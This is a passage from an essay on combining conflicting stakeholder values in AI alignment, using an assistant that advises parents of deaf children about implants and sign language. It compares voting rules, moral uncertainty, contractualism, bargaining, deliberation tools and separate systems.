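### Voting on the voting rule

If the groups disagree about how to combine their preferences, the developers may settle nothing by asking them to vote on the method. In an invented example that shows why, seventeen people rank three draft principles for the assistant, P, Q and R.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
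|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | P | R | Q |
| 6 | Q | R | P |
| 4 | R | Q | P |

Plurality voting picks P, which has the most first-place votes. A runoff eliminates R, whose four supporters move to Q, and Q beats P by 10 to 7. Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, picks R with 21 points against 16 for Q and 14 for P.

Now the same people vote on which rule to use, and each ranks the rules by their outcomes. The seven who like P best, for example, put plurality first, Borda count second and the runoff third. The table of votes is the same as before, with rules in place of principles, so each rule selects itself. A third vote, on how to choose the rule, would end the same way.

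Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* gives a similar case with 19 voters, in which four rules each select themselves because exactly one rule leads to each option on the first ballot. With a different list of rules, a rule can reject itself. If the 17 people choose only between plurality and Borda count, ten of them prefer R to P, so plurality picks Borda count. Borda count would also beat the runoff, by 11 to 6. The supporters of P needn't accept these wins as a reason to adopt Borda count, because deciding by two-way contests is yet another voting rule.

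Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, asked which rules would always choose themselves over any rival rules, whatever people's preferences were. He considered rules that treat all options alike and pick an option if everyone ranks it first. With at least three options, the only such rules that always choose themselves are dictatorships.

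This test may be too hard, because the list of rivals can include absurd rules that no society would consider. Koray and Slinko therefore allow only efficient rivals, which never pick an option if everyone prefers some other one. Even then, an efficient rule that always selects itself is either a dictatorship or a rule that picks whichever efficient option a fixed person likes least. They also acknowledge that people may care about rules for their own sake. A parent who would gain from a dictatorship might still vote against it. If signers and parents shared enough convictions of this kind, the third premise would be false and a vote on the rule could succeed.

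Another possibility is to require only that a rule be stable. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) define a constitution as a voting rule for ordinary business and a rule, possibly different, for amendments. They call a constitution self-stable if the society, following its amendment rule, would not vote to change it. They prove that a self-stable constitution always exists, but that in many societies a constitution with the same rule for both purposes is not self-stable.

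A voting rule can be stable without being fair. If the 17 people needed a two-thirds majority, or 12 votes, to replace their voting rule, they would keep whichever of the three rules they started with, because no change has more than 11 supporters. A stable rule also leaves open who may vote, and that question leads to another regress.

### Looking for the correct standard

Someone who believes that one standard is correct may think neutrality doesn't matter and the developers should look for the right answer, even if some groups reject it. But the developers can't be certain which standard is right, so philosophers of moral uncertainty suggest dividing confidence among several. Suppose the developers have 60 per cent confidence in the medical view, on which Y is better by 10 points, and 40 per cent in the cultural view, on which X is better by 20. Multiplying each margin by the confidence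 in that view favours X, by 8 to 6. But the two views have no common unit of value. If 20 points on the cultural view were worth only 12 on the medical one, Y would win, by 6 to 4.8.

Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model tries to avoid the need for a common unit. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates negotiate. Gabriel objects that whoever used such a method would still have to convince people who assign different probabilities. Conitzer and colleagues mention a related idea in which ethical principles act as voters and rank an AI system's answers. One principle might concern access to speech and another access to a signing community. Someone would have to write the list of principles, and splitting one principle into two could increase its influence, as splitting a group does.

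Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. This could resolve disagreements that come from ignorance. But it depends on people's wishes converging as they learn more, and better evidence wouldn't settle questions such as what makes a childhood good.

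Gabriel doesn't think alignment should depend on finding the true moral theory. Even people who had found it couldn't expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, so aligning AI with it would impose their values on others. With a powerful technology, this could become domination. He assumes it is wrong to impose even a correct standard on people who reject it. Someone who accepts the standard may deny that, especially when the dispute affects a child who had no part in it. Gabriel himself warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices.

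Unclear membership causes few problems for methods that weight moral theories by probability, because a theory's probability doesn't depend on who counts as Deaf. It matters more for extrapolated volition, which has to start from a particular population. The improved wishes of the assistant's current users could differ from those of everyone its answers affect.

### Agreeing on the assistant's role

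Groups that disagree about what is good for deaf children may still agree about how an adviser should behave. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role instead of trying to satisfy everyone's combined preferences. All relevant stakeholders would negotiate these norms, and different systems could have different ones.

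Tan and colleagues distinguish a person's judgment about a particular norm from that person's overall preferences. A signer may want every deaf child to sign and still think that a medical adviser must mention implants. A surgeon who favours early implants may accept that an adviser must say how much results vary. Together they could rule out answer Z and any answer that does not say how much results vary.

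Gabriel proposes something similar, using John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. He sees human rights as a promising source of such principles, but notes that rights against harm have wide support and leave many choices open, while rights to goods and services give more guidance and have less support. In the implant case, both sides can find support even in an agreed text. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to facilitate the learning of sign language, and it also recognises a right to the highest attainable standard of health.

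The approach depends on agreement about the assistant's role. Y fits if the assistant is the first step in a referral service, while X fits better if it is a general source of information for families. Groups that disagree about the answers may therefore end up disagreeing about the role instead. Norms are still a good starting point, because the developers would learn which requirements every acceptable answer has to meet.

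A person's group membership matters little here, because a norm needs general agreement and groups carry no weights. Who counts as a stakeholder at all matters more than it does in a majority vote, because one more objector could block a norm.

### Choosing principles that everyone could accept

If people can't actually agree, developers could ask what they would have reason to accept. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Thomas Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. His view is a form of contractualism, which bases morality on principles that people could justify to one another. Scanlon compares individuals' complaints one at a time, so small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh one person's serious loss.

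A child who grows up without a full language has a strong complaint against a principle that lets the assistant leave out sign language, and a child who would have done well with an implant has a strong complaint against one that lets it leave out implants. Both complaints support covering both options early, but they don't settle which should come first. People who hold the medical and cultural views will also disagree about which complaints are reasonable, so judging the complaints can again depend on a disputed standard.

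Contractualism works well when group membership is unclear because complaints belong to individuals. A child with a cochlear implant has the same complaint whether or not anyone counts the child as Deaf.

Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, people choose principles without knowing their own place in society or moral beliefs, so they cannot favour themselves. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe, and might want to keep it under human control and avoid large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose.

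Laura Weidinger and colleagues tested a simple version of the veil of ignorance in 2023, in five studies with 2,508 participants. In one task, each participant and three computer players gathered wood from separate territories, some richer than others. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that could help the group. Participants who didn't know whether their territory would be rich or poor were more likely than those who knew to tell the assistant to help the worst-off player. They also explained their choices in terms of fairness more often, and were more likely to stick with them after learning their position.

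These results suggest that a veil can reduce self-interest, but they don't show that it resolves a conflict of standards, because wood counted as success for every player. Someone who doesn't know whether they value hearing or a signing community can't tell which position is worst. Theorists also disagree about what people would choose behind a veil, with Rawls expecting them to give priority to the worst off and Harsanyi expecting them to maximise average welfare, since each could turn out to be anyone. The same scores can therefore favour X under Rawls's rule and Y under Harsanyi's.

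The veil of ignorance removes the incentive to claim membership falsely, because nobody knows which claim would help them. But the developers would need a list of the positions people might occupy, and splitting a group into smaller ones can reveal a position worse than any on the original list.

### Bargaining

People can strike a deal without sharing a standard, as long as each prefers the deal to what happens without a deal. In 1950 John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over this fallback. Doubling one party's scores doubles the product for every possible deal, so the choice stays the same. The method therefore doesn't require comparing the parties' welfare.

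Suppose signers and parents negotiate over how much of an answer covers sign language. The signers get one point for each per cent of the answer that covers it, and the parents get one point for each per cent that doesn't. If each side's fallback is worth 10 points, the product of their gains over the fallback is largest when sign language gets 50 per cent of the answer. But parents can get advice from clinics, so their fallback may be much better. If it is worth 50 points and the signers' is still worth 10, sign language gets only 30 per cent.

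A group in a weak position therefore gets a worse deal, even if its weakness results from past injustice. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which bases a theory of morality on bargaining, restricts how people may acquire the advantages they bargain with. But a standard is again needed to decide which advantages count.

Bargaining is especially vulnerable to unclear membership. If the developers recognise signers with and without implants as two parties, and each keeps the original group's preferences and fallback, sign language's share rises from 30 to about 37 per cent. Each party also needs someone authorised to accept a deal for it. Most people deafened late in life have no such negotiator, and a deaf infant can't take part.

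### Using rankings alone

Alamdari and colleagues offer a way to combine preferences without comparing welfare or negotiating. They study systems that choose actions as their situation changes. A policy specifies how likely the system is to take each action in each situation. The researchers represent every possible policy as a point in a geometric space, according to how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. Each person's score for a policy is the fraction of this space that the person likes less than that policy. If someone prefers a policy to 80 per cent of the space, that person gives it 0.8, whatever scale the person's rewards use.

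Adding these fractions gives a version of Borda count. Another method, maximum quantile fairness, finds the policy whose lowest fraction is as high as possible. Alamdari and colleagues proved that there is always a policy whose fraction is at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, for everyone. Choosing the policy at the centre of the space achieves this without using anybody's preferences, so the guarantee is modest and most of the method's benefit comes from searching for a better policy.

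The researchers tested the methods on a simulated problem with five warehouses and limited inspections. In one version, each of five agents cared about a different warehouse. Inequality between the agents, on a scale where 0 means none, was 0.44 when the program maximised total reward, 0.29 when it maximised the lowest reward, and 0.02 with maximum quantile fairness. The test suited the new methods, because the researchers gave the agents rewards on different scales and measured inequality after rescaling each agent's results to a range of 0 to 1.

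That rescaling treats the distance between a person's worst and best outcomes as equally important for everyone, so it also relies on a standard. If signers have more to lose than parents, the method hides the difference. The fractions also depend on which policies the space contains. Alamdari and colleagues say they would need better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, situations and actions, and a language model has far more possible answers than that.

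They also apply the proportional veto core, a fairness condition that does not need group labels. It lets x per cent of people veto about x per cent of the options. If a fifth of the stakeholders all prefer more than four fifths of the possible answers to Y, they can exclude Y without proving that they are Deaf. As with core stability, the list of stakeholders has to come from elsewhere, and a group whose members disagree may be unable to use its veto.

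### Writing a common statement

Those methods take preferences as fixed, whereas discussion can change them. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described the Habermas Machine, a system that helps small groups find common ground. Each participant writes an opinion, and a language model drafts several statements for the group. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses the predicted rankings to choose one. The participants criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

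In a project with more than 5,700 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. Such deliberation could weaken the first premise if signers and parents came to judge by more similar standards. It could also help by leading people to agree on what the question is, even if no one changed their mind about the answer.

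But people can endorse the same words and mean different things. Gabriel discusses a review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed substantially over what the principles meant and how to apply them. Signers and surgeons could all accept that families need "balanced information" and still disagree about whether X or Y provides it. The developers would have to test a statement by asking participants which answers it allows.

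Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a group has no collective will independent of the procedure used to find it. Polls, clustering programs and language models each build in assumptions about what makes a result representative. They therefore think that statements produced this way should help people understand one another but not bind them. On this view, a common statement could show the developers where agreement may be possible, but it wouldn't give them authority to impose an answer.

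The Habermas Machine needs only a list of participants, so nobody has to decide who is Deaf. Unclear membership is a problem only if someone presents the statement it produces as the view of whole groups.

### Building separate systems

The groups may not need a single decision. Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to diners who can't agree on a restaurant and split up so that everyone eats somewhere they like. Developers could divide people in advance, for example by building a system for each country from its own citizens' feedback. They could also collect feedback first and use it to form the groups.

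Separate systems work best when each one affects only the people who chose it. An assistant built by signers for signers wouldn't change what hearing parents learn about deafness. A parent who has never met a Deaf adult might not know that a second assistant exists, or why to consult it. The parent's choice of assistant would also shape the life of a child who had no say in it.

Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily and conflict. A hospital's assistant might tell a family to wait before signing while a school's assistant tells them to start at once. Some institutions, such as a national government, may also need one system for everybody.

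Dividing people between assistants in advance requires membership rules, and a signer with a cochlear implant might fit neither assistant. If anyone can use any assistant, no one has to prove membership to get advice. The developers of each assistant would still have to decide whose feedback shapes it.

### Keeping the conflict open

Chantal Mouffe accepts that no neutral settlement exists. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every consensus excludes somebody and that presenting it as the result of reason hides the power behind it. She wants democratic institutions to turn enemies into adversaries, who keep challenging whoever has won but accept each other's right to fight for their views.

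An assistant that followed this advice would tell parents that signing Deaf people and many clinicians disagree, and explain why. It would treat its current wording as a decision that people can reopen. LaCroix reaches a similar position from a different starting point, arguing that technical design alone can't solve misalignment, so institutions have to manage it over time and let affected communities contest decisions.

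Neither argument removes the need to choose. Describing both sides takes up space, and an answer that describes them equally is close to X. A clinician who thinks delay harms children could fairly object that such an answer makes a medical question look more open than it is. Mouffe's adversaries also share a standard, because they are all committed to liberty and equality, even though they interpret these values differently. Her approach still requires less agreement than the others do.

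This approach depends less on membership than the others because anyone can object to an answer, whether or not a group recognises them as a member. However, people with more time, money and organisation will object more often.

### When the developer decides

Parents keep asking about implants while these disputes continue, so the assistant has to give them some answer. By default the developer decides which, even if nobody at the company thinks about it, because ordinary training on users' comparisons will usually favour the hearing parents' standard. Consulting the public doesn't necessarily change this, since the companies that asked the public about their own rules kept the final decision. In Barbera and Jackson's terms, a constitution that only the company can amend is stable for as long as the company is satisfied with it.

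Under this default, a company can correct an answer quickly when new evidence appears, and families who receive false information know whom to hold responsible. But the company also has a stake in the dispute. Most of its use comes from hearing parents, so it has a reason to give them answers they find reassuring.

The developers should therefore present the choice as their own, not as what stakeholders want, and say which standard they applied. They can also separate the parts of an answer that both sides accept from the part they dispute. For example, both sides might accept that the assistant should try to prevent irreversible losses. A child who lacks a full language in the early years may never make up the loss, and clinicians warn that a late implant may work less well. These risks support telling parents about both signing and referral in the first reply, but they don't settle which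 comes first. The developers would have to choose the order, publish their reasons, and state what evidence or objections would lead them to change it.
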